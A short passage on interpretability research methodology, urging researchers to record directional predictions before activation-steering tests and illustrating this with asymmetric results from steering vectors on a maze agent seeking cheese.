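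Researchers should also write down their predictions before each test, including which behaviour should stay the same. A large network offers so many units, directions and strengths to try that researchers can probably find an edit that produces almost any effect. Mini and colleagues' results show why predictions should also specify the direction of each effect. Subtracting the difference between activations with and without cheese made their agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. Adding a vector that represents the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. If each vector simply increased or decreased the pursuit of a goal, all four effects should have occurred, but only two did.
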